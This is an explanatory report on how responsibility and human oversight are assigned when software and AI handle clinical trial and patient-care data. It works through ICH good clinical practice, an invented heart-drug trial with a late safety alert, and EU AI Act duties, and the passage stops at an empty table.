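# Human control and responsibility in automated clinical data analysis

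## How clinical data are collected and analysed automatically

Clinical data are records about people's health, such as blood pressure readings, laboratory results, scans and doctors' notes. In a clinical trial, researchers test a treatment on volunteers and use the data to draw a conclusion about it. In patient care, a clinician uses the data to decide what to do for one patient. The same heart trace can serve either purpose, but an error in it has different consequences. Because a trial compares groups, a few random mistakes make the comparison only slightly less precise, but a mistake that affects one treatment group more than the other can produce a false conclusion about a drug that thousands of people will later take. In patient care, errors are not averaged across a group, so one wrong value can lead a clinician to send home a patient who should have stayed in hospital.

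A data pipeline is the chain of steps that takes clinical data from capture through transfer, cleaning and analysis to a decision. People once carried out nearly all of these steps with paper forms and keyboards. Software now does much of the work, partly because there are more data than staff can handle. *Insights Informing Strategies for Optimizing the Collection of Clinical Trial Data* (Getz, Botto and colleagues, 2025) examined 105 trial plans from 14 drug companies. The average phase III trial, a large late-stage trial run before a company seeks approval, now collects about 5.9 million data points, up from 3.6 million in 2020 and 0.9 million in 2012. The mix of trials differed between those years, so the exact growth rate is uncertain, but the volume has almost certainly grown. Nearly a third of the phase III data came from procedures that served minor or exploratory aims, or that sites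 repeated more often than the trial's aims required. Getz and colleagues suspect that AI may be part of the reason, since cheap processing gives companies less reason to limit what they collect.

### From the patient to the decision

Data capture creates the first record of an observation. A nurse used to write a pulse on a paper form; in most trials staff now type it into an electronic case report form, a set of web pages with fixed fields for each participant. Sensors can record for days with no staff present. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (Knapen, van Kruchten and colleagues, 2026) reports that the use of sensor-based measures in industry trials rose tenfold between 2019 and 2024, and that more than 100 such measures served as primary endpoints, the outcomes a trial mainly sets out to test. In patient care, "ambient" AI tools record the conversation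 between doctor and patient and draft the note that the doctor used to write. The original record of an observation, whatever its form, is the source record, and anyone who doubts a later copy has to check it against the source record.

Transfer moves data out of the source record. In the traditional method described in *Data Flow Construction and Quality Evaluation of Electronic Source Data*, a research coordinator reads the hospital record on the investigators' authority, and somebody then types the values into the trial database. *Development and validation of an open-source pipeline for automatic population* cites estimated error rates for manual entry of between 2.3% and 26.9%. This wide range mainly shows how much the rate depends on the site and the data. Hospitals in the Italian region of Liguria replaced part of this copying early. In *Ten Years of Medical Informatics and Standards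 Support for Clinical Research*, Mora, Giannini and colleagues (2023) describe a network in which doctors copied the records of HIV patients by hand until 2013, when programs began to fetch laboratory results daily from three hospitals. They note that software avoids the random errors of hand copying. However, a faulty transfer program, such as one that misreads the unit of a single test, will repeat the fault in every record it handles, although one correction to the program can then repair them all.

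Automatic transfer also covers less data than its designers intend. Ghanim, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility assessment of an EHR-integrated research platform for prospective data collection*, followed 82 cancer patients at four US practices whose hospital records fed a trial database. Of 43,941 data points, 91% were eligible for automatic transfer, but only 67% were transferred automatically, and staff typed in the rest. One cause was that the link could transfer test results but not the fact that a test had not been done, which staff had to enter by hand. Excluding out-of-range values, the sponsor's staff queried 5.2% of the typed data points and 2% or less of the transferred ones. That is encouraging, although the study came from the platform's vendor and a drug company and had no comparison group.

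Cleaning means finding values that are missing, impossible or inconsistent with one another. Data managers used to read through listings and send each doubtful value back to the site as a query. *Bridging the Past and Future of Clinical Data Management* (Musik, Sasin-Kurowska and Panczyk, 2025) describes the software that has since taken over parts of the job. Electronic forms run edit checks, which flag a missing or inconsistent value as the user types. Software robots log in under their own accounts, compare the trial database with an outside laboratory's file and post queries about mismatches. Newer tools use AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out several steps towards a goal. *As the dream of the autonomous clinical trial dawns* (Buntz, 2026) describes one that can flag when a participant has started a new medicine but the safety system shows no matching illness.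 People still raise queries too. In the study by Ghanim and colleagues, the sponsor's staff opened 5,617 of the 5,752 queries, and automatic checks produced the other 135.

Coding turns free text into standard terms, so that "felt his heart racing" and "fluttering in chest" are both recorded as palpitations. Derivation computes new variables from the raw ones, and every derived variable involves a choice about how to define it. The *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* trial, which used a patch to screen people for an irregular heart rhythm, defined atrial fibrillation as at least 30 continuous seconds of a compatible trace. A threshold of 60 seconds could give fewer diagnoses from the same recordings. Programmers used to write such transformations by hand. Buntz describes a product from the software company eClinical Solutions in which agents read the raw data and the specification,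 write and run the programs that convert the data to a standard layout, and show a reviewer a confidence level for each conversion.

Analysis produces the estimates that people act on. In trials, statisticians run programs that follow a plan written in advance. Heart monitoring needs an earlier round of analysis, because a person or a program must first find the abnormal rhythms in days of heartbeats. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* compared an AI model with 167 certified technicians on 14,606 recordings that averaged 14 days each. Panels of cardiologists then judged a sample of 5,235 events. The model found 98.6% of the critical rhythm disturbances, compared with 80.3% for the technicians. The technicians missed such a disturbance in about 44 of every 1,000 patients, while the model did so in about 3. Human reading is therefore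 a poor default standard of safety for this task, although the model raised more false alarms for someone to sort out, at 12 per 1,000 patient-days against the technicians' 5.

The process ends in a decision, such as a sponsor concluding that a drug works, an investigator taking a participant off it, or a cardiologist prescribing a blood thinner. Vendors who spoke to Buntz in August 2026 said a person was involved in this decision in every case they knew of. But a clinician who works from a list of alerts decides only about the patients the software has put on that list.

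### Rules, statistical models and language models

Three kinds of software do this work, and a reviewer needs to know which kind produced an output, because their faults look different.

A fixed rule is an instruction that a person wrote, such as "flag any pulse above 200". It always gives the same answer for the same data. It fails on cases its author did not foresee, but anyone who can read the rule can find the fault.

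A statistical model learns its behaviour from examples. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes how rhythm detection moved from simple thresholds to neural networks, one of which was trained on 91,232 recordings. That network scored 0.837 on a measure that balances missed events against false alarms, while the average cardiologist scored 0.780. The review warns that these figures come from the developers' own test data. Such a model makes some errors even when it works as intended, and its error rate can rise when the patients or the device differ from those in the training examples. These errors cannot be traced to a single line of code, and finding out how often they occur means comparing the model's outputs with answers already known to be right.

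A language model, trained on very large collections of text, can leave out a crucial detail or write a fluent sentence that the source record does not support. Buntz gives an example from outside medicine. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used language-model agents for much of their analysis of roughly 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents wrote well over 1,000 pages, often failed to highlight the most important findings, and made errors that the researchers caught only later. Clinical agents work under much tighter limits, as Buntz points out. Even in a hospital, though, an omission from a plausible page is harder to notice than an impossible number in a table.

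These kinds of automation can also be combined. For example, a language model can write a conversion program, which then works like a fixed rule. A person can read and test the program before anyone relies on it.

### An invented trial

Suppose a drug company tests a new medicine for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. It enrols 400 participants at several hospitals; half take the drug and half take a placebo. Each wears an adhesive patch that records the heart's rhythm. The endpoint is the share of recorded time that a participant's heart spends in atrial fibrillation. The company must also collect data on adverse events, which are any medical problems that arise during the trial, whether or not the drug caused them.

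| Step | What happens in the invented trial | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The patch records heart rhythm; hospital staff write their usual notes | Sensor software |
| Transfer | Programs export patch files and hospital records every night | Fixed rules |
| Cleaning | Edit checks flag missing, impossible and conflicting values | Fixed rules |
| Coding | A model reads the hospital notes and drafts 20,000 adverse-event entries, about 50 per participant | Language model |
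| Derivation | A neural network marks the irregular stretches; code adds them up and computes the endpoint | Statistical model, then fixed rules |
| Analysis | A program compares the drug group with the placebo group | Statistical program |
| Decision | The company concludes whether the drug works; doctors at the hospitals act on safety problems | None |

Four parties share the work. The drug company is the sponsor, the person or organisation responsible for starting, managing and financing a trial. An investigator at each hospital is responsible for the trial and its participants there. The sponsor has hired a company, called a service provider, to run the database and the language model and to monitor patch alerts. A manufacturer supplies the patch and its software.

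Suppose the patch software misses a dangerous run of fast heartbeats, nobody phones the participant, and she collapses at home. Asking who was "in charge" will not help much, because the phrase covers four separate things.

Responsibility is the duty to do a task or to see that it is done properly. The service provider was responsible for the alerts, including noticing when a patch that should produce alerts had stopped doing so. Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome, and it stays with its holder when the task is delegated. The sponsor must therefore answer for the safety of the trial even though it paid another company to monitor the patches. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. The manufacturer might be liable here if a court found the patch defective, although the law differs from place to place. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand,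 check, correct, override or stop an automated system. In this trial, the investigator exercises oversight and can open the raw trace, overrule the software and take the participant off the drug.

In a small hospital study, one doctor and her employer might hold all four. Large trials normally spread them over several firms, which does no harm in itself, but the danger is that something gets missed between the firms. The investigator had the authority to overrule the software, but this did not give her meaningful control that night because no alert reached her.

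### Before, during and after

Human oversight can take place at three moments, and a pipeline can use a different one at each step.

Review before action means that nothing takes effect until a person approves it. In the invented trial, a safety reviewer would accept or correct each drafted entry before it enters the database. Venu Mallarapu of eClinical Solutions described his company's practice to Buntz as "agent proposes and human disposes". This approach gives the reviewer the most power but takes the most time. Reviewing 20,000 entries at two minutes each would take one person about 667 hours, or about 17 working weeks. A meeting brief from the Duke Clinical Research Institute, DCRI (2026), states that reviewing every AI output is not feasible at scale. Reviewers in a hurry are also more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough independent checking,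 so requiring approval for every entry can lead them to approve entries indiscriminately.

Supervision during operation means that a person watches the system as it acts by itself and can step in. A data manager might follow the nightly exports on a screen and halt them when one hospital suddenly sends no laboratory results. Supervision works for faults that become visible while there is still time to act. It works badly when the supervisor has gone to do something else, and the freedom to do so is much of the appeal of agents. Pamela Tenaerts, chief medical officer of the trial software company Medable, told Buntz that users often leave the agent to work and come back for its findings.

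When work is reviewed afterwards, a reviewer might compare a sample of adverse-event entries with the hospital notes, or a second programmer might recompute the endpoint. This comes too late to help the participant who collapsed, but it can reveal patterns that can't be seen in a single entry, such as a language model regularly leaving out dizziness. Later review suits trials better than patient care, because a trial team can often correct an entry months later, before the final analysis, while a patient in care has already had the treatment.

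Later review depends on an audit trail, which is a secure, time-stamped record of who or what created or changed data and, where needed, why. Mallarapu's list of what his company logs is a fair guide to the trail's contents: what triggered the agent and whom it acted for, the input data and their version, the program and its output, the agent's version, and the human decision with its reason and time.

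*Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes a trial that combined automated analysis with human review. An algorithm belonging to iRhythm, the patch company, analysed each recording, and iRhythm's technicians reviewed the candidate findings before a report went to the study team in Oxford. Automatic alerts covered the rhythms that the team thought needed action. The team did not read the traces again, so the people who reviewed the findings before any action was taken worked for the firm whose algorithm they were checking.

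### How far automation has spread

AI has spread quickly in clinical care, and most US physicians now use it professionally. *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, a release from the American Medical Association, reports that the share rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* puts the share at 72%, based on the same survey of 2,051 physicians, so the exact figure is uncertain. The most common uses were summarising research and writing up care, which are quite different from choosing a treatment.

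Figures for institutions show the same trend. A market-research survey of 120 US health systems found that 75% were using at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% in 2025 (Fierce Healthcare, *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*). *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that by June 2025, 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using record software from Epic, the country's largest supplier, had adopted AI that drafts notes from conversations. The study counted adoption by health system and included installations still under way, so some of those hospitals may not yet have been using the AI.

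Trials are further behind, and the evidence is weaker. The most detailed figures come from Medidata's *How is AI Being Used in Clinical Trials?* (2026), an Everest Group survey of 200 senior decision-makers at drug companies, biotechnology firms and contract research organisations (service providers that run trials). Medidata, which sells clinical trial software, commissioned the survey and has an interest in showing rapid adoption. A third of organisations use AI in a handful or a majority of their trials, and the rest are exploring or piloting it. While 69.5% use it to integrate and standardise data, only 29% said that AI had met or exceeded their expectations overall. The 29% figure is more credible because it runs against Medidata's commercial interest. According to the consultancy Bain, 65% of sponsors and contract research organisations are piloting AI in trials, and 16% are reshaping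 jobs and workflows around it.

Medidata (2026) announced in May that 63% of respondents to the Everest survey mandate human oversight of AI. The announcement does not break this figure down by type of oversight, so it could include both a firm whose staff approve every output and one whose staff check a sample once a year.

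## Assigning responsibility in clinical trials

A company that requires human oversight of AI still has to decide who does the overseeing. For trials of medicines, the main rules on this are in the *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common technical standards. Good clinical practice is ICH's standard for running trials on people. The guideline consists of eleven principles, an Annex 1 that explains how to apply them, and an Annex 2, which ICH adopted in June 2026. Annex 2 covers trials that collect data away from the hospital or reuse ordinary health records, and the invented trial of a heart drug does both.

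Under Principle 10, a sponsor may transfer tasks to another firm and an investigator may delegate them, but each keeps "overall responsibility" for them. ICH uses "overall" and "ultimate" responsibility to mean accountability, while the duty to do the task properly passes to the firm that takes it on. The sponsor or the investigator is therefore accountable to participants and regulators at every step of the data pipeline. A service provider is accountable to whoever hired it. A responsibility table can never list software as the accountable party, because software cannot be held accountable.

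### The investigator's duties

A qualified doctor on the investigator's team is responsible for each participant's medical care during the trial, and many of the investigator's duties about data follow from that. Under section 2.12.3, the investigator is responsible for the timely review of data that could affect a participant's eligibility, treatment or safety. This includes data from outside the hospital, and ICH's examples are central laboratory results and scans read by a central facility. The patch recordings are similar, since they concern the investigator's patient but never pass through her hospital.

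She can review only the data she receives, so the same section says the sponsor should give her timely access. ICH does not define "timely", so the protocol, the trial's written plan, has to define it for each kind of data. A dangerous heart rhythm may require a phone call within minutes, while a slightly raised cholesterol result can wait for the next visit.

Under Section 2.12.5, the investigator should ensure that the data the hospital reports to the sponsor are accurate, complete and on time. She should also review and endorse them at milestones agreed with the sponsor, such as an interim analysis (a planned look at the results before the trial ends). If ten hospitals share the 400 participants equally, each investigator will have to endorse about 2,000 of the drafted adverse-event entries, which would take 67 hours to read at the pace assumed earlier. ICH does not specify how much an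 investigator must read before she endorses the data, so she could sign after a careful check or none at all. She and the sponsor should agree in advance what her signature covers, for example every serious event and a random sample of the rest.

Before the trial starts, the investigator also has to define what counts as a source record and where to find it. ICH's definition includes data from wearables and sensors. In the invented trial, the source record of a participant's heart rhythm is therefore a file on someone else's server, so she needs a working login to it.

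### The sponsor's duties

Under Section 3.16.1, the sponsor should specify beforehand what data the trial will collect and how, with a data flow diagram if necessary. For the invented trial, the diagram would show patch files going from the manufacturer's server to the service provider's database and then to the sponsor's statisticians. It would also need an arrow for urgent alerts from the provider to a doctor's phone, so whoever draws it would have to find out which doctor answers at night.

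The sponsor should also ensure that data-capture tools are validated before anyone relies on them, and keep a record of the important computer systems. The record should state what each system does, how it connects to the others, whether it has passed validation and who manages it. Bregnhøj, a Danish regulator who helped write the guideline, explains in the slides *Data Governance* who is responsible for each system. The sponsor is responsible for the systems it puts in place and for checking whether the hospital's own systems, such as the patient record, are good enough for the trial. The investigator or the investigator's hospital is responsible for any system the hospital sets up specially for trials. By this division, the language model is the sponsor's system, even though it reads the hospital's notes.

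Investigators should have timely access to the data, but ICH tells sponsors not to share data that could reveal the treatment. In the invented trial, neither doctors nor participants know who is taking the drug and who is taking the placebo. A doctor who saw a participant's time in atrial fibrillation drop sharply might guess that he was on the drug, and this could influence how she treated him or judged his symptoms. A sensible protocol would therefore hide the running totals of atrial fibrillation from investigators but alert them immediately to every dangerous rhythm.

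The sponsor should not have exclusive control of captured data either, because it could then make changes that nobody else could detect. Suppose that only the sponsor holds the patch results, and an employee raises one placebo participant's time in atrial fibrillation from 4% to 9%. The hospital has no original figure to compare with the new one. If the hospital or an independent host holds a copy of the original, comparing the two will reveal the change. Hiring a service provider to run the database doesn't necessarily solve this problem. If the provider takes instructions only from the sponsor and gives investigators no independent view of their data, the sponsor arguably still has exclusive control in practice.

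Annex 2 of the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (European Medicines Agency, 2026) adds two duties that are important for automated pipelines. One concerns health data from outside the trial, such as the notes that hospital staff write for ordinary care. Sponsors remain responsible for overseeing how these data are extracted from the hospital system, linked to records of the same person from other sources, and transformed into the trial's format, whoever owns the data or does the processing. For example, if a hospital's IT department writes an export program that cuts off every note after 1,000 characters, and adverse events go missing as a result, the sponsor is still responsible for the loss even though it did not write the program and does not own the notes.

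To meet this duty, the sponsor needs access to individual records and, for important data, the source records behind them. Hospitals sometimes refuse this access. At a joint workshop of the US, British and Canadian regulators, Barbara Wright of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described a trial in which an investigator refused access under regional privacy law, and neither the sponsor nor the inspectors could check the source data (Nashed, Wright and Wakelin-Smith, 2024, *Sponsor Oversight in Clinical Trials*). It is much better for the sponsor to settle access before choosing the hospital.

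The other duty is for sponsors to pass on sensor data in a way that is "relevant, meaningful and manageable", so that the investigator can make timely medical decisions. A heart beats roughly 100,000 times a day, so raw traces from 40 participants would give the investigator about four million heartbeats a day, more than anyone could read. But a hospital can cope with the false alarms from automated alerts. At 12 false alarms per 1,000 patient-days, the rate of the AI model in the electrocardiography study described earlier, the same 40 participants would produce about one every two days.

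### Outsourcing

Section 3.6 applies Principle 10 to contracts and lets a sponsor transfer any or all of its tasks. The sponsor should choose suitable providers, put the arrangement in writing before work begins, and update it when the tasks change significantly. It should also oversee the important work, including any that a provider subcontracts. Providers should manage the quality of their work and report incidents that might affect participants' safety or the trial's results.

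It makes sense to leave accountability with the sponsor because the sponsor chooses the provider, sets the budget and benefits from the result, while the participant has usually never heard of the provider. If accountability passed to whichever firm did the task, a sponsor could reduce its own share by hiring more firms.

Any task that a contract does not specifically transfer stays with the sponsor, so a vague contract leaves the sponsor responsible for work that it may believe somebody else is doing.

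A precise contract also needs someone to check that the provider keeps to it. In another of Wright's cases, a firm hired to monitor trial sites fell behind with its visits, and nobody discovered the sites' failings in time to correct them. Several sites treated people who should not have been in the trial, and several gave wrong doses. Data from these participants ended up in the final data set. Nashed and colleagues suggest questions for sponsors to ask about a contract, such as whether the vendor may subcontract or change the study plan, and whether an audit before signing and another at the end are enough. For the monitoring of patch alerts, a contract that answers such questions would state:

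- the hours during which staff watch for alerts, and the longest acceptable delay before a doctor hears of one;
- whom the provider phones first, and whom it phones if nobody answers;
- how both sides will notice if alerts stop arriving altogether;
- whether the provider may use a subcontractor or update its software without the sponsor's consent;
- the sponsor's right to inspect the original patch files and the server logs;
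- how soon the provider must report a failure.

The sponsor should have access to a provider's performance figures and test the important ones. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* describes the case of Pieces Technologies, whose AI wrote clinical summaries for US hospitals. In 2024 it settled with the Texas Attorney General, whose investigation had found that the company's advertised error rates were probably inaccurate. Doctors and nurses had relied on the summaries without an independent check of the error rate.

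When the sponsor hires a firm to do work that belongs to the investigator, the investigator makes the final decision on whether the firm is suitable and has to oversee its work. This is easy to overlook in the invented trial, because the sponsor chose the company that runs the language model. But the model drafts adverse event reports, and reporting those events to the sponsor is the investigator's job. Each investigator should therefore receive enough information about the model to accept or refuse it, and should know that she can refuse.

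### A responsibility table for the invented trial

The rows of the table come from the data flow diagram. For each row, the sponsor records who does the task, then decides whether the task is the sponsor's or the investigator's, which determines who is responsible for it. The last column lists the relevant sections of the guideline, with "A2" for Annex 2.

| Step | Who does the task | Who answers for it | What to put in writing | Sections |
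|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The manufacturer supplies the patch; hospital staff fit it | Sponsor for the patch and its software; investigator for correct use | Validation results; where the original file is and how to open it | 2.12.2, 2.12.4, 3.16.1(d) |
| Transfer | The service provider and hospital IT staff run the nightly exports | Sponsor | Data flow diagram; a nightly count of records sent and received | 3.16.1(c), 4.2.5, A2 3.4.1 |
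| Urgent alerts | The service provider forwards them; a hospital doctor responds | Sponsor for delivery; investigator for the medical response | Time limit, phone numbers, backup if the server fails | 2.12.3, 3.9.6, 4.3.6, A2 3.2.5, A2 3.9.1 |
| Cleaning | The provider's data managers raise queries; hospital staff correct values | Sponsor for the checks; investigator for the hospital's values | List of checks; how the investigator agrees to any change by the sponsor | 2.12.5, 3.16.1(i), 4.2.4 |
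| Coding | The language model drafts adverse-event entries; hospital staff approve them | Investigator for the content; sponsor for the model | The investigator's acceptance of the provider; who approved each entry | 2.3.1, 2.7.2, 3.6.5, 4.3.4 |
| Derivation | The patch software marks irregular stretches; the provider's programmers compute the endpoint | Sponsor | Exact definition of the endpoint; software versions | 3.16.2(c), 4.3.4 |
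| Analysis | The sponsor's statisticians | Sponsor | Analysis plan; checks on the programs | 3.16.2(a), 3.16.2(b) |
| Decision | The sponsor's medical team judges the drug; hospital doctors treat participants | Sponsor for the conclusion; investigator for each participant's care | Named decision-makers and their deputies | 2.7.1, 3.9.4 |

Four of the rows divide accountability between the sponsor and the investigator before the final decision, and these need the most care. If a row lists only "sponsor and investigator", each may assume that the other is dealing with the matter. The table should specify when one party's accountability ends. For an alert, this could be when a doctor at the hospital confirms that she has received it. The sponsor would then still be accountable for an alert email that nobody had read.

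The coding row is the most open to dispute. A sponsor might prefer the provider's own safety reviewers to approve the drafts, because they are quicker and already know the software. The guideline allows this if the investigator delegates the task to them. But these reviewers have never met the participant, and the investigator would still be responsible for what they approved. Hospital staff take longer to approve drafts, but they can ask the participant what happened.

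The second column should replace "service provider" with a job title, a phone number and a deputy, since a company name is not enough. The sponsor should revise the table whenever a vendor or system changes. At Nashed and colleagues' workshop, Jason Wakelin-Smith, a British inspector, noted that sponsors commonly assess risks at the start and then fail to review the assessment after such changes.

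### An alert that arrives two days late

Suppose that early on a Tuesday morning, a participant's patch detects a potentially fatal run of fast heartbeats. The patch software marks the event as urgent and sends an alert to the service provider's server. The alert stays in a queue there because an update on Monday stopped the program that forwards messages. The investigator receives it on Thursday morning. By then the participant has collapsed at work and is in intensive care.

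The service provider failed at the task it had taken on. It should have tested the update and noticed that no messages were leaving its server. It also had to tell the sponsor about the failure as soon as it found out, since other participants might have been in danger.

The sponsor is responsible for the delay, although none of its employees worked on the server. Under Annex 2, its protocol should have described how signs of a safety problem would reach the investigator in time and what she should then do. Under Annex 1, there should also be a backup procedure in case a system essential to participants' safety fails. A daily test alert to each hospital would have revealed the fault within a day, and an automatic warning about unsent messages could have done so within minutes. If the sponsor had neither, its oversight was inadequate, even with a provider whose record was excellent.

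Once the sponsor knows about the failure, it has to act on the immediate hazard and find the cause. It must first check whether alerts about anyone else are stuck in the same queue. If the failure breaches the protocol or good clinical practice in a way that could significantly affect participants, the sponsor should also analyse the root cause, prevent a repetition and, where local rules require it, inform the regulator or the ethics committee.

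On these facts, the investigator did nothing wrong before Thursday. Her duty to review data promptly could not cover an alert she could not see. After the collapse, she has to ensure that the participant gets adequate medical care. She must also report the event to the sponsor immediately after learning of it, with her view on whether the drug caused it. A phone call from a hospital on Wednesday evening would start the reporting duty, even though the alert had not yet arrived.

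The manufacturer's patch worked as intended. Liability is a separate question, which the guideline leaves largely to national law.

Small changes to the facts would change these answers. If the contract covered alerts only during office hours, the rule on gaps would leave the night-time task with the sponsor, even if no one there realised it. If the alert had also appeared on a web page that the investigator had to check every morning under the protocol, she would share the blame from Tuesday morning onwards. One of Wright's cases shows what can go wrong at the hospital's end. Participants in that trial kept electronic symptom diaries, and the system sent automatic emails about missed entries. The investigator could see the diaries live but failed to keep the emails or follow up properly on the missed entries. Wright asked whether the plan for using the diaries had been complete. If it was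 not, the sponsor may also have been responsible.

### The objection that responsibility is too diffuse

The guideline can be used to assign responsibility for the delayed alert afterwards, but critics doubt that such rules are enough to prevent one. Muller, van Rijssel and van Thiel (2025), in *Diffused responsibilities in technology-driven health research*, discuss an AI system that sets each participant's dose in a decentralised trial, where much of the work happens away from the hospital. They argue that such technology spreads responsibility over so many people and tools that each becomes less able to fulfil their part. A wrong dose could start with a faulty sensor, a poorly trained model or a doctor who accepted the model's advice, and no one involved may see enough of the process to notice. According to the trade-press article *AI And The 'Diffusion' Of Responsibilities In Decentralized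 Trials*, published by Citeline, experts think that current guidelines point in the right direction but are not specific enough to deal with this problem.

The texts leave many details unspecified. Oversight should be "appropriate" and access "timely", and AI is treated as another computerised system, with no separate rules. The association of contract research organisations, commenting on the draft of Annex 2 to the European Medicines Agency, asked for clearer wording on how investigators oversee local doctors and nurses who carry out trial tasks.

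Defenders can reply that ICH never meant the guideline to be complete. It has to work for a small study of a familiar drug as well as for a trial with sensors in ten countries, and no single time limit for alerts would suit both. ICH leaves the details to the protocol and to written agreements, and its definition of an agreement explicitly covers how the parties divide tasks. Investigators seem to want this flexibility. In interviews for *Roles and perceived responsibilities of investigators and pharmacists*, a study of how trial teams watch for harmful drug interactions, they asked for clearer individual responsibilities but also for the freedom to adapt them to each trial, for instance in the protocol. Muller and colleagues similarly propose that sponsors map the responsibilities, look for obstacles to fulfilling them and set up communication channels.

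Each side is right about a different duty. Under the guideline, the sponsor remains accountable for any of its tasks that nobody else has taken on. But the ability to do the work can still become diffuse, and a contract fixes this only if it is specific and somebody checks that people follow it. Wright's cases suggest that sponsors don't always write specific contracts or check that they are followed. Regulators choose such cases for their failings, though, so the cases can't show how common the problem is.

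*Clinical trial site readiness for decentralized trials* suggests going further than better contracts by recognising an organisation, instead of one person, as the investigator. This has some appeal for the night-time alert, since a hospital can staff a rota but one doctor cannot cover every night for a year. ICH already allows "investigator" to include the institution where national rules require it. But a qualified doctor would still need to take the medical decisions, and an organisation makes it easier for individuals to assume that a colleague is on duty, so the rota would need to name someone for every shift.

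*Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* proposes that a named person must authorise three kinds of action before an AI system carries them out: changing the protocol, withdrawing a participant and escalating a safety problem. The first two requirements are sensible, but the third could cause the kind of delay that harmed the participant in the invented trial if software had to wait for permission before telling a doctor about a dangerous heart rhythm. Software should send the alert at once and leave the treatment decision to a person.

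### Where the rules apply

ICH cannot enforce its guideline, so how binding it is depends on the regulator. In the European Union, the principles and Annex 1 have applied since July 2025. The European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines adopted Annex 2 on 25 June 2026, and it takes effect on 15 January 2027. Contracts for trials that will still be running then should include the new duties now.

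The United Kingdom has gone furthest in turning the text into law. According to *Clinical trials for medicines*, from the British medicines regulator (MHRA), compliance with the principles has been a legal requirement since 28 April 2026. The annexes are guidance, but sponsors and investigators must have regard to them and document a sound reason for any departure. Inspectors expect trials that support an application to market a drug to comply with the annexes as well.

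British law also binds anyone who performs a sponsor's functions under an arrangement with the sponsor, and it expressly counts developing and maintaining trial-specific computer systems among these functions. If the delayed alert had happened in a British trial, the service provider could have broken the law as well as its contract, though the sponsor would still have been responsible for the trial.

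In the United States, the FDA published the principles and Annex 1 as guidance in September 2025. FDA guidance makes recommendations, while federal regulations set the binding duties. A sponsor with American sites should check whether the agency has also issued Annex 2, but the FDA's final guidance on decentralised trials, completed in 2024, already addresses remote data. *New Approaches to Clinical Trials for Rare Diseases* points out that the regulatory requirements for a drug trial are the same whether participants come to the hospital or wear a patch at home.

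## Assigning responsibility in patient care

In a clinical trial, the sponsor remains responsible for any task that nobody else has taken on. Ordinary care has no sponsor, so a task may be left unassigned because everyone assumes somebody else is doing it. The duties also come from separate sources. Professional rules bind the clinician, device and AI laws bind the manufacturer and the hospital, and data protection law binds whoever controls the data. The hospital has to fit these duties together before it switches a system on.

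Suppose the invented trial is over, and one of its hospitals now uses the heart patch in its cardiology clinic. The manufacturer's software sends alerts about dangerous rhythms. Another program calculates each patient's risk of stroke to help the cardiologist decide who should take a blood thinner. An ambient AI scribe drafts her notes.

### The four parties

The clinician is accountable for her medical judgement and for the record she signs. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so it decides who works with the software and how much time they have. The manufacturer, which EU law calls the "provider" of an AI system, decides how the software behaves and what the clinician sees on the screen.

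The data controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For patient records this is usually the hospital. A scribe company that follows the hospital's instructions is only a processor, but if it keeps recordings to improve its own product, it probably becomes a controller for that use.

| Party | Main duties | What to settle before the first patient |
|---|---|---|
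| Clinician | Judge the patient's case; correct or reject wrong outputs; sign the record | Which outputs she must check, and against what |
| Hospital, as deployer | Choose the system; name, train and support the people who oversee it | Names, deputies, hours of cover, and who may switch the system off |
| Manufacturer | Build a system that people can oversee; test it; state its limits | Known types of error, notice of updates, a contact for faults |
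| Data controller, usually the hospital | Process data lawfully and accurately, and be able to prove it | Whether the vendor may reuse recordings; how a patient can contest a decision |

The hospital appears in two rows, often represented by departments that seldom talk to each other. Its privacy officer may approve a scribe because the recordings are secure, even though nobody has asked the cardiologists how long they need to check a note.

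### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is generally high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. This category includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, but generally not devices in the lowest risk class, which manufacturers certify themselves.

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The manufacturer must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match the risk. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

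- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is working abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

With the heart patch, the cardiologist would need to see the stretch of trace behind an alert, not just a message reading "urgent", and know which rhythms the software tends to miss. She would also need a way to reject the finding without it reappearing in the record the next morning.

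Under Article 26, the hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities.

A hospital could break Article 26 even if it has named someone for every oversight role. Suppose it appoints a cardiology nurse to oversee the patch alerts. She has taken the manufacturer's course and is competent, but she lacks authority because only a consultant may suspend the system. She also still has all her previous work, and without time for oversight she arguably lacks support too. The Act does not specify how many patients or alerts one person can oversee, and it leaves the hospital free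 to organise its own staff, so the hospital has to set those limits itself.

Since July 2026, the Act's general training rule has only required manufacturers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", not to guarantee any individual's level. Meeting that rule is not enough for the people a hospital names as overseers, because Article 26 requires them to be competent.

### When these duties begin

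Neither article is binding yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it law in July 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, from the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that the 2028 date covers most medical devices that contain AI.

| System | Date from which Articles 14 and 26 apply |
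|---|---|
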